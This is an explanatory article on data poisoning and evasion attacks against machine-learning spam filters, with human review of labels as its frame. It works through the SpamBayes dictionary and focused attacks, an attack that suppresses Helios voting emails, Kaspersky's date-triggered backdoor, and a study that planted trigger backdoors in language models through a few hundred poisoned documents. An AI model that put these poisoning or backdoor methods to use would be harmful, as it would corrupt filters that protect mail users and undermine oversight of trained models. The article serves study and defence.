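# Human oversight of AI spam and phishing filters, and attacks on the data that train them

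## How mail filters learn, and why attackers go after the training data

A spam filter is a program that scores each incoming message and sorts it as wanted or unwanted. Early filters followed rules that people wrote by hand. Gmail, Yahoo Mail and Outlook have long relied on filters that learn rules from examples, according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). Engineers also call such a filter a classifier. The examples, known as training data, are old messages, each with a label: "spam" for unwanted mail, "ham" for legitimate mail, and often "phishing" for messages that pose as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access.

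Learned filters spread in response to the industrial spam of the mid-2000s, much of which came from networks of hijacked home computers. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how mail providers moved from blocklists that administrators maintained together to classifiers that learned from the mail of many customers. Providers with more mail could train better classifiers, and a few large services came to handle much of the world's mail. Gmail alone had more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google product director Wen (2024) in *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

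A provider cannot be sure that everyone who sends mail to its users or clicks "report spam" is honest. An attacker can therefore add messages or false labels to the training data so that the filter learns what the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead changes a message until an already trained filter misjudges it. A common proposal for protecting filters against both attacks is to have people keep reviewing them.

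### One message through the filter

Suppose a message claims to be from a parcel company and asks for a small customs payment. The provider's software notes the address of the sending server and checks whether the domain's owner authorised that server to send. The filter then splits the message into features, which are properties a program can count. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives examples such as which words are present, how often each word appears compared with its frequency in ordinary language, and how often short runs of characters appear. Runs of characters help against spammers who misspell a telltale word, because some of the runs survive the misspelling.

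In a simple filter, training gives each feature a weight, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains. A word that appeared in 80% of spam messages and 2% of legitimate ones raises the score. Larger models combine features in less transparent ways, but they can also produce a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder or quarantine; otherwise it goes to the inbox. Some filters also have a middle range, such as SpamBayes, a statistical filter that Barreno's group at Berkeley studied, which marks some messages "unsure".

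Say the parcel message scores just under the threshold and lands in the inbox. The recipient sees through it and clicks "report spam". The click attaches a label, and the message joins the training data. At the next retraining, a learning program looks for the rule f that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x is a training message, y is its label, and f(x) is the verdict the rule would give it. The function ℓ sets a penalty for each disagreement between verdict and label. The second term penalises complicated rules, with λ setting how heavily, so that the program does not simply memorise its examples. A false label counts as much as a correct one, because no part of the total depends on whether a label is true.

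Barreno and colleagues assume in their analysis that the defender can get true labels, for instance from people who sort the training mail by hand, which is a big assumption for a large mail service.

### Labels and drift

A user labelled the parcel message, and user feedback is the source of labels that providers emphasise most. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, called it key to Gmail's filtering. The filters learn when someone marks a message as spam or signals that a sender's mail is welcome. Microsoft's *Enhancing how we handle promotional mail* (2026) announced a sorter for advertising mail that users can also train, by moving messages.

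Clicks are an unrepresentative sample, though. *The War Against Spam*, a short 2007 account of Google's mail defences by its engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reported that many users clicked rarely or never. Those who did click marked only the filter's mistakes, so the provider had to guess which of the remaining messages the filter had sorted correctly. That guess can be badly wrong even when nobody is attacking the filter. Suppose a new scam reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 people report it. A provider that treats unreported mail as ham will train on 300 copies labelled "spam" and 700 labelled "ham", and the filter will learn that the scam is probably legitimate.

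Paid staff are another source of labels. *Submission result definitions in Exchange Online Protection and Defender for Office 365* lists four checks that Microsoft runs when a customer reports a message. The company checks the sender's authentication and whether the customer's own settings overrode the filter, re-examines links and attachments, and has human graders review the message. Graders sometimes disagree, which is one reason a customer may get the answer "unknown". In a post about the process, Microsoft said it confirms reports before updating any filter because "trusting every submission can be a critical security loophole". Users make mistakes, and they disagree about whether messages such as newsletters are spam.

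This checking has drawbacks. Microsoft warns customers that its personnel might read what they submit, though it normally bars them from reading customer mail. Some United States government customers get no grader review because their data is not allowed to leave the organisation. Graders also make mistakes. Microsoft's *Ability to Disagree with admin submissions analysis* (2025) announced a way for customers' security staff to dispute a result.

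Labels can also come from outside lists and from other software. Microsoft uses third-party feeds to decide which web addresses are malicious, and a filter's owner can use such a list to label every training message that contains a listed address. Google's 2007 system kept running counts of spam and ham for each sender, based partly on clicks and partly on automatic classification, so the filter's earlier classifications affected later ones. More recently, Google has given some of the checking to a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen said the model reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before, but published no figure for how often its classifications match those of a careful person.

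A provider constantly needs fresh labels because mail changes. Training relies on stationarity, the assumption that future mail comes from the same distribution as the training mail. Real mail drifts away from that distribution, so a filter trained on older mail becomes less accurate. Some of the drift is innocent, as when new shops open or people write about new things, and spammers cause the rest on purpose. Taylor and colleagues observed that during a concerted campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, the source and content of the messages could change hourly.

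Slower changes can make whole families of features useless. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside pictures, where filters that analysed text could not find it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features.

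### Two kinds of error

A filter makes a false negative when it lets a harmful message through and a false positive when it blocks a legitimate one. Lowering its threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. Wen's figure for Gmail, that it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, reflects only false negatives, so a filter that blocked every message would score higher.

A phishing message can harm its reader far more than an unwanted advertisement, so Taylor and colleagues suggested giving errors on phishing a higher penalty. Providers still have as much reason to worry about false positives, because a user can delete and report spam that reaches the inbox but may never learn that an invoice or job offer went to the spam folder. If a service of Gmail's size hid one legitimate message per user per year, it would hide almost seven million a day.

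Google's engineers cited how rarely users check their spam folder as a sign of the filter's precision. Further on, they listed the same habit as an obstacle to training, since people who rarely open the folder rarely report the mistakes in it. The habit is much better evidence that labels are missing than that the filter is precise.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, has produced false positives on a large scale. For two days in April 2025, one of its learned models sorted legitimate messages as spam, particularly those with Adobe links, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Microsoft said this happened because the messages resembled those in spam attacks. A day later, a learned model began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam, and the repair took about a week, BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reported.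 In February 2026, false positives came from an updated rule for web addresses that Microsoft had meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. The incident lasted seven and a half days, according to the times in Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026).

Microsoft blamed its own models and rules for all three failures. An attacker who wanted the same result would have to train a filter to classify ordinary mail as spam.

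### The Berkeley classification of attacks

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems by three properties, and later work has largely kept their scheme.

*Influence* describes whether the attacker controls any of the training data, as in a causative attack. In an exploratory attack, the attacker controls none of it, but sends messages to the trained filter and may observe how it handles them.

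*Security violation* describes the type of error the attacker wants to cause. An integrity attack gets harmful mail past the filter as false negatives. An availability attack makes the mail system less useful, usually by causing false positives.

*Specificity* is how many messages the attacker cares about. A targeted attack concerns one message or one recipient, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of messages. The Berkeley group treated specificity as a scale with many positions in between.

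The three properties vary independently, which gives eight classes. The group illustrated the classes with invented email examples, summarised here with a few added details.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, integrity** | A spammer sends harmless messages that reuse the words of one planned advertisement, so that the retrained filter lets that advertisement through. | The spammer has many variants of the advertisement and needs the retrained filter to pass any one of them. |
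| **Causative, availability** | An attacker sends spam that contains the words of one expected message, such as a competitor's offer, so that the retrained filter blocks the offer. | The attacker's spam contains ordinary words of all kinds, and the retrained filter blocks much of everyone's normal mail. |
| **Exploratory, integrity** | A spammer rewords or disguises one particular advertisement until it passes. | The spammer tries changes on many advertisements and sends whichever passes. |
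| **Exploratory, availability** | An attacker sends spam in one victim's name, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce messages and angry replies. | The attacker does this to many people, for instance to a whole organisation. |

The attack in the first row works because a filter that only counts single words cannot distinguish a sales pitch from a harmless sentence made of the same words. The provider must retrain on the decoys before the real campaign starts, which limits the attack. Some words are also so typical of spam that a few harmless uses will not offset their association with it.

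Exploratory attackers face different limits. Disguising an advertisement too heavily makes it less likely to sell anything, and a spammer needs some way to see whether a message got through. For that reason, Google's engineers chose not to list the spam folder in order of score. The ordering would have helped users find the filter's mistakes, but it would also have helped spammers who regularly tested their own messages. This defence against evasion leaves the provider with fewer labels for training.

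Biggio and Roli call causative attacks poisoning and exploratory attacks evasion, which are the more familiar names. Researchers in this field have studied evasion longer. Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could defeat simple learned filters while leaving the message readable.

Barreno and colleagues also defined the two kinds of attack precisely by writing them as games. In the exploratory game, the defender chooses a learning procedure, which produces a filter from data the attacker has not touched, and the attacker then chooses the mail the filter will classify. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses all or part of the distribution of the training mail. The outcome depends on both the filter and the mail it classifies, so an attacker who poisons the training data can influence both, rather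 than the mail alone.

### Why the training data is a target

Anyone can send mail to a mail provider, and the provider may train its filter on that mail, so an attacker may be able to tamper with the training data without breaking in. Barreno and colleagues considered this realistic because many filters train on all available messages. Labels are harder to control. If staff label the training mail by hand, the attacker can choose the text of a message but not its label. When users supply the labels instead, an attacker can open accounts and label messages, and spammers have used accounts they control to report their own spam as "not spam".

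Poisoning can also affect more mail than evasion. Evasion works only for messages that carry a particular disguise, and only until the provider learns to recognize it. A poisoned filter misclassifies later messages that the attacker never touched, including mail between people the attacker does not know. If one filter serves many customers, the damage affects all of them. Pooling their mail also protects them, however, because an attacker needs far more messages to make up a given share of a large training set.

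In 1993, Kearns and Li proved a general limit on how much corrupted training data a learner can tolerate, a result that Barreno and colleagues restate. If the learner must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent it from succeeding when β is at least ε/(1+ε). The share that is enough to spoil a filter therefore shrinks as the required accuracy rises. It is just under 1% of the training data for an error rate of 1%, and just under 0.1% for an error rate of 0.1%.

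The theorem describes a worst case, in which the attacker can write anything into the examples they control, including the labels. Not every learning system fits its assumptions, and it does not predict how a particular mail filter will perform. Berkeley researchers did, however, disable SpamBayes by controlling 1% of its training mail.

Checking the data would stop much of this, but labels take a lot of work to check. A person has to open the message, and sometimes has to know whether the recipient asked for it. Google's engineers wanted a filter that could adapt to a new campaign from a small number of samples, but such a filter will also learn quickly from a few false reports. Microsoft is slower and may update its filters with a report only after a period of evaluation, which leaves customers to block the sender themselves in the meantime.

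An attacker whose poisoning attempt fails loses some mail and perhaps some accounts, but can try again before the next retraining. Barreno and colleagues describe a repeated version of their game, in which both sides remember all earlier rounds. Repeated retraining also helps the defender, because if the provider discards old training mail, the effect of a successful attack fades unless the attacker keeps sending poisoned mail.

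Providers also have defences other than the classifier that an attacker might poison. Google's 2007 system combined hand-written rules, rules inferred by a learning program, and clustering of messages. It checked senders using Sender Policy Framework, in which a domain's owner publishes the servers that may send its mail, and DomainKeys Identified Mail, which adds a digital signature. Mail from a source with a very low reputation went straight to spam, so an attacker who had corrupted only the weights of certain words would still have had to get past that check.

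The large filters of the mid-2020s are layered in the same way but have more parts. Microsoft describes four phases. The first blocks servers and domains with bad reputations before their mail enters, though the company concedes that attackers now get past these blocks fairly easily. The second checks who the sender is and learns whom each user normally corresponds with. The third examines content using antivirus software, learned models that score the header, body and links, and isolated machines that open suspicious attachments. The fourth works after delivery and can remove a message from the inbox once Microsoft has recognised it as malicious. Google added another learned model late in 2024. When the existing defences flag a risky message, this model evaluates hundreds of signals and selects a protection, a role Wen compared to that of a supervisor.

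Using several layers limits what an attacker gains by corrupting any one of them, but the layers are not independent. In 2007, Google computed reputations partly from the same clicks that trained its rules, so false reports could damage both.

### The claim for human review

The case for human review rests on the claim that continuous review by people keeps filters accurate and unbiased. Some rules and policy proposals now rely on this claim. "Accurate" has to mean that the filter makes few errors of both kinds on the mail arriving now, and "unbiased" that its errors do not fall more heavily on some senders or recipients than on others. Google's engineers ran into a version of the bias problem in 2007, when they found it surprisingly hard to make the system work as well in Japanese as in English, partly because some languages do not make clear where one word ends and the next begins.

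People can check a filter's training at several points, but each check has a weakness. Reviewers who check labels see only messages that somebody reported or sampled, so they may never see a legitimate message wrongly sent to a spam folder that nobody opens. Reviewers who check the filter's verdicts judge one message at a time, so they can miss a poisoned filter's errors when the pattern is visible only across many messages. Before releasing a new version, a provider can also test it on a golden set, a fixed collection of messages that people have checked and that the new version must judge correctly. This test catches errors only on mail that resembles the set, and drift makes new mail resemble it less every month unless people keep updating the set.

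## The SpamBayes experiment: a filter disabled through 1% of its training mail

SpamBayes was a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It used no hand-written rules, so its verdicts depended entirely on the mail it had trained on. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in the Berkeley group tested a causative availability attack on it, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

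### How SpamBayes scored a message

SpamBayes broke each message into tokens, which were mostly words but also included parts of web addresses and pieces of the header. It recorded whether a token appeared in a message and ignored how often. For each token w it then calculated a raw spam score:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the token w. A token scores 0 if it appears only in ham and 1 if it appears only in spam.

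In a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a word that appeared in 1 spam message and 10 ham messages has a raw score of 1/11, or 0.09, which is strong evidence of ham. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing the word and they enter the training data as spam, the word appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and still only 10 ham messages, so its score rises to 0.91. Under the same attack, a more common word with the same starting score, seen in 20 spam and 200 ham messages, rises only to 0.37 because it had already appeared in 220 messages.

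One sighting could give a word an extreme score, so SpamBayes pulled the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is the neutral value, and s sets how much weight it carries. The defaults were x = 0.5 and s = 1, according to Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral thesis. With those defaults, the correction hardly slows the attack:

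| Word | Training messages with the word before the attack | Raw score, before → after | Corrected score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, in the attack messages | 1 spam, 10 ham | 0.09 → 0.91 | 0.125 → 0.905 |
| Common, in the attack messages | 20 spam, 200 ham | 0.09 → 0.37 | 0.093 → 0.373 |
| New to the filter, in the attack messages | none | none → 1 | 0.500 → 0.995 |
| Rare, absent from the attack messages | 1 spam, 10 ham | 0.091 → 0.089 | 0.125 → 0.123 |

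A word that the filter has never met, such as the name of a new product, goes straight from neutral to almost certain spam.

To judge a whole message, SpamBayes took up to 150 tokens whose scores lay furthest from 0.5 and ignored any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combined their scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher had devised for pooling independent tests:

S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

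H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln (1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

Here χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of tokens used. By default, SpamBayes labeled a message ham if I was at most 0.15, spam if it was above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. A message with ten usable words, all like the rare word in the table's first row, would score below 0.01 before the attack and above 0.99 after it.

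### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to an attack message did not change the scores of other words, and a message's score never fell when the score of one of its words rose. Nelson and colleagues concluded that adding more words could never weaken an attack, so an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's mail would do best to include every possible word. Because nobody can send such a message, the group simulated it and also tested two feasible versions, which they called dictionary attacks. One used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other used the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

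The group let the attacker write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and required every attack message to enter the training data labeled "spam".

The test mail came from a public collection built for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research event that sets common benchmarks. The collection draws on internal mail from the energy company Enron and holds 92,189 messages, 52,790 of them spam. In the main runs, the group trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on messages they had held back.

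With 101 attack messages in the training data, or 1% of the total, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in real mail. The simulated attack with every word soon caused the filter to mark all ham as spam. Nelson's thesis also reports tests with a training set of 2,000 messages, three-quarters of them spam, in which 1% attack messages were again enough to make the filter unusable.

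Nelson and colleagues considered marking legitimate mail "unsure" nearly as bad as marking it spam, because a filter saves users little time if they have to search an "unsure" folder for real mail. They expected such users to turn the filter off, which would let the attacker's advertisements reach the inbox.

Nelson and colleagues themselves qualified the 1% figure, because each attack message contained a whole dictionary. At 2% of the training data, the 204 attack messages held 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original mailbox in the Usenet version, and 7 times as many in the English one. By proportion, the ratio at 1% would still be above three. The group conceded that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect, but considered the number of messages more visible. A provider that checked for abnormally long messages would have caught these attacks easily, so the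 experiment measured how few messages an attacker needs rather than how well they can be hidden.

### The focused attack

A dictionary attack damages everyone's mail, while the group's focused attack is meant to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. In their example, a contractor sends a customer spam containing the names of the competing company, its products and its employees, so that the customer's filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam.

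The group chose 20 ham messages at random as targets and trained the filter on a mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew almost all of the words could keep the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent only 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

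A partial guess works because the spam scores of the words the attacker includes rise steeply, while the scores of the words left out fall only slightly, as in the last row of the table. A few names can therefore outweigh a page of ordinary text.

The number of messages this attack needed is unclear. Nelson and colleagues described the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of the 5,000 training messages, and 16% would be 800. They listed both 6% and 16% among the experiment's attack sizes, so either the count or the percentage could be wrong. Even 6% is a much larger share than the dictionary attack needed, although this attack's messages are far shorter.

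### Why correct labels do not help

Having people check the labels would not stop either attack, because the labels are correct. The attack messages are unsolicited and usually look like junk. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter on the same experiments, describes them as mail that an uninformed person would probably label as spam.

The attack does damage because a person labels the whole message as spam, but SpamBayes counts that label against every word in it, including the competing company's name. A reviewer who marks the contractor's mail as spam is right that the recipient didn't want it. To stop the attack, the reviewer would have to judge whether the filter should learn from the message, which depends on what legitimate mail will arrive later.

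Retraining the filter only on its own mistakes would not necessarily keep the attack messages out either. Nelson and colleagues noted that the attacker can try to write messages that the current filter misjudges.

The group did not study the effect of inspecting the training data for suspicious messages. They expected attackers to adapt to checks on message size or word frequencies. A person who skimmed the training mail would still notice a message containing 90,000 words. The focused attack is harder to recognise, because its messages carried headers from real spam and could contain only the words of an ordinary business letter.

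Attack mail was always trained as spam, and the group considered this rule a limit on the attacker. With false ham labels, an attacker could also get spam into the inbox. Spammers attempt this when they report their own mail as "not spam" to webmail providers.

### Two defences

The group's more successful defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter trains on it. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the mail already collected. It then trains one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, and counts how many extra mistakes the new message causes on the test messages. It does this for five random draws and rejects the message if the average number of extra mistakes is large.

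Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, repeating each version 15 times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

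The group called this result preliminary. Despite the perfect score, the margin was fairly narrow, since the most damaging ordinary message did almost two-thirds as much harm as the least damaging attack message. With a wider variety of ordinary spam, the two ranges of harm might overlap.

RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack message is meant to affect one future message, which is not among the 50 in the test. A golden set has the same weakness, since it cannot contain a bid that the competitor has not yet written.

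The other defence leaves the poisoned mail in the training data and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam might still score higher than ham even when both have shifted. The program trains on half of the mail and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, it then computes

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

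The value g(t) is the share of errors at threshold t that are missed spam. The program sets the lower and upper thresholds where g is 5% and 95%, or 10% and 90%.

With the new thresholds, the filter marked no ham as spam at any attack size and only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up 1% of the mailbox. Nelson and colleagues described both defences as successful in their conclusion, but this one would leave the user to sort nearly all the spam by hand.

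### Doubts among filter developers

Spam filter developers had argued for years before the Berkeley experiment about whether poisoning worked, mostly against Bayesian filters, which, like SpamBayes, use word counts to estimate how likely a message is to be spam. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that opinions seemed to follow commercial interest. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. Paul Graham, whose writing had inspired many Bayesian filters, also said it had little effect. He argued that the words most typical of a person's legitimate mail, such as friends' names and work terms, differ for each recipient, and that spammers have no way to discover them.

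Graham-Cumming, who worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, reviewed the published tests. In his own test, adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. He could find words that got the spam through, but this took 10,000 messages to a single user and a hidden image that signaled when a message arrived. Blocking remote images would have defeated this method.

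He also tested a new attack that flooded a filter with spam messages, each containing one random eight-letter word. Every new word slightly diluted the scores of real spam words. The filter caught 99.80% of spam before the attack and almost 97% after 341,700 of these messages. The attack took more than 3,000 poison messages for each of the 101 additional spam messages that got through. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

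Most of the studies Graham-Cumming reviewed concerned attempts to get spam delivered. Only one measured whether poisoning made filters block legitimate mail. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to spam and trained a filter on it. The share of mail marked as spam that really was spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming recommended regular retraining as a defence. Retraining works against a spammer who pads advertisements with innocent words, but it also trains the filter on any dictionary messages an attacker has sent.

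SpamBayes developers raised more specific doubts in 2004, after Wittel and Wu reported that adding 50 common words to a spam message could get it past the filter. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a message to the developers' mailing list, could not see why this should work, because common words ought to score between 0.4 and 0.6 and SpamBayes ignored words in that range. In the same discussion, Pitt pointed out that the test messages had lost almost all their header information, which real spam always carries. He also expected that once enough spam contained common words, continued training would make those words neutral or even signs of spam. He gave this as a reason padding would stop working, but a dictionary attack damages the filter through the same change in word scores.

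The Berkeley paper reached the SpamBayes users' list in April 2008. In the thread *interesting paper*, Mason (2008), one of the three people behind the Dalhousie study, remarked that the attack was very similar to the one in that study and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how large the attack messages had to be, suggested limiting the number of tokens a filter learns from any one message, and thought RONI might be worth adding. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained a filter by hand.

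Mason's observation is good evidence that dictionary attacks were uncommon. Spammers make money from messages that arrive, and they gain from a dictionary attack only if the victim gives up on the filter. The observation is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because the victim of such an attack sees some ordinary spam and then fails to receive one message.

Nelson's thesis reproduces four real messages that he considered suspiciously similar to dictionary or focused attacks. None of them advertised anything. Three contained many rare words, and the fourth repeated words more often, perhaps to avoid a SpamAssassin rule against messages with too many different ones. Spammers might have sent them for other reasons, such as testing which addresses worked, so they are not proof that anyone was deliberately poisoning filters.

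Several other filters used the same learning method, including BogoFilter, SpamAssassin and the one in the Thunderbird mail program. SpamAssassin combined the learned score with hand-written rules, so Nelson expected an attack on it to do less damage or perhaps none.

### Suppressing voting invitations

In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (2017), Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz applied the focused attack to an election run on Helios, an online voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research has used to elect its board. Helios emails each voter a link, a voter ID and a password, and a voter who never sees that email cannot vote. Helios does nothing further if someone does not vote, so an election under attack would appear to run normally.

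The researchers trained Bogofilter on 11,000 messages from the Enron collection. They wrote 50 attack messages of 115 words each, which alternated words from Helios's standard emails with words from typical spam. After each attack message, they checked how the filter scored 12 genuine emails from four invented elections. The scores rose sharply after only a few attack messages, and the researchers pushed genuine voting emails above Bogofilter's default spam threshold of 99%. Even when the filter had trained on the full Enron collection, fewer than 50 attack messages were sometimes enough.

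These results weaken the objection about message size, because an attacker who knows the template of the message to be blocked does not need a dictionary. Fifty messages of 115 words contain fewer than 6,000 words in total, less than a single dictionary message, and Mason's proposed limit on tokens would not have stopped them.

Jonker and colleagues called this a feasibility test. They used one filter and assumed that the attacker knew the voters' addresses and the approximate wording of the emails. They also assumed that the victim would mark every attack message as spam. The attack therefore depends on a diligent user, unless Bogofilter is set to train on its own classifications. It would harm the election only if voters also overlooked the missing invitation and officials failed to remind them to check their spam folders.

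The researchers did not try the attack on Gmail. Helios runs real elections, and they feared that even a crude experiment might teach Google's shared filter to hide genuine invitations, and that they would be unable to undo the damage. They also noted that an attacker could exploit such a filter by opening an account and reporting the attack messages there, without sending mail to anyone else. They did not test whether this would work on a service with Gmail's volume and account checks.

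They suggested that voters add the election's email address to their trusted senders. Election officials could also announce by text message that invitations had gone out. Both remedies work around the filter and leave the poisoned data in place.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

Bogofilter and SpamBayes are simple programs that count words. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes a similar test that the security company's engineers ran on a neural network called DeepQuarantine. The network examines technical parts of a message's header, such as the order of the fields and the name of the sender's mail program. It holds suspicious messages until the rest of the filter has had time to update and scan them again. Its training data is labeled by Kaspersky's other anti-spam software, without human review.

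The engineers imagined an attacker who wants to delay a competing company's mail. The attacker sends messages whose contents are obviously spam but whose headers resemble the company's, so that the software correctly labels them as spam. This is a version of the focused attack that uses header fields instead of words.

They mixed such headers into clean data in several proportions, from 0.1% to 10%. Once the poisoned share passed 5%, the network was strongly inclined to quarantine the company's real mail. Yet its precision (the share of its spam verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of all spam that it caught) barely changed, so Kaspersky could have released the poisoned version. These scores stayed stable partly because the engineers added the same proportion of poison to the test data as to the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream of mail. The poisoned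 headers were therefore labeled as spam in the test too, and catching them counted as correct.

To poison 5% of a training set of 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which the company's monitoring would probably detect. The engineers then reduced the number of messages needed by using a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular marker is present. Their marker was a date in the header, chosen so that the network would quarantine the company's mail on the day of its release. Poisoning 0.1% of the training set, or about 100,000 messages out of 100 million, was enough to shift the network's verdicts.

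In a third experiment, the engineers used a date one year after the release, and no test showed any sign of the poison. They considered this the most dangerous case, but their published result is that the tests missed the poison. The harm a year later is inferred from the earlier experiment.

Kaspersky's engineers had trouble finding a reliable check for poisoning. On large samples, standard statistical tests found significant differences even between two clean versions of the network. On small samples they often found none, because the sample might not include any mail from the targeted company. The Wasserstein metric, which measures the distance between two distributions, worked better. The engineers used it to compare the scores that the old and new versions gave to legitimate mail, and it exposed the poisoning in their experiments except when the attack was set for a date a year away.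 For delayed attacks, they recommended a detailed audit of the training data.

### Poisoning language models

Mail providers now use language models for some of this work. Google, for example, uses them to review user reports. These models learn from billions of words of public text, which anyone can add to. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models harder to poison.

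Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so that the finished model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

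The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This does not contradict the limit that Kearns and Li proved, which concerns the share of data an attacker needs to raise a learner's overall error rate. A backdoor barely affects that rate, because the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

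SpamBayes has a similar property for rare words. If the filter trains on equal amounts of spam and ham, 101 attack messages raise the raw score of a word seen in 1 spam and 10 ham messages to about 0.91, whether the mailbox holds ten thousand messages or ten million. Pooling many customers' mail protects common words, because they appear in more messages as the mailbox grows, but it gives little protection to a name that hardly anyone else uses.

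Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning is closer to what a mail provider does when it adapts a language model to detect spam and phishing. The researchers noted that companies often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but added that how practical this would be was less well studied.

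The study tested simple behaviours, not mail filters. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that companies normally give a model before release, and they called earlier evidence on that point inconclusive. Cleaning the data before training is another possible defence, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reported in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisons survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

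## Fake "not spam" reports at large webmail providers

Users of a webmail provider supply many of the labels that train its spam filter, whereas the attacker in the SpamBayes experiment could write messages but not label them. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) warned that spammers could create accounts at open services such as Yahoo Mail and use them to train the filter to let their mail through. Four of the five authors worked at Yahoo's research division.

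Two years later, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reported that spammers were already using large collections of hijacked accounts to give filters false feedback, a practice the paper called vote gaming. Bots, programs that act on the spammer's orders, logged in to the accounts and reported spam as "not spam".

### What the fake votes achieve

Spammers filed fake "not spam" reports partly because of how providers judged senders. According to Ramachandran's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), spam made up 90% of email at the time, and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) sent more than 90% of that spam. Providers and blocklists gave each sending address a reputation based on its past behaviour, but they could not keep up with new addresses. A hijacked computer is therefore most useful to a spammer before its address gets a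 bad reputation.

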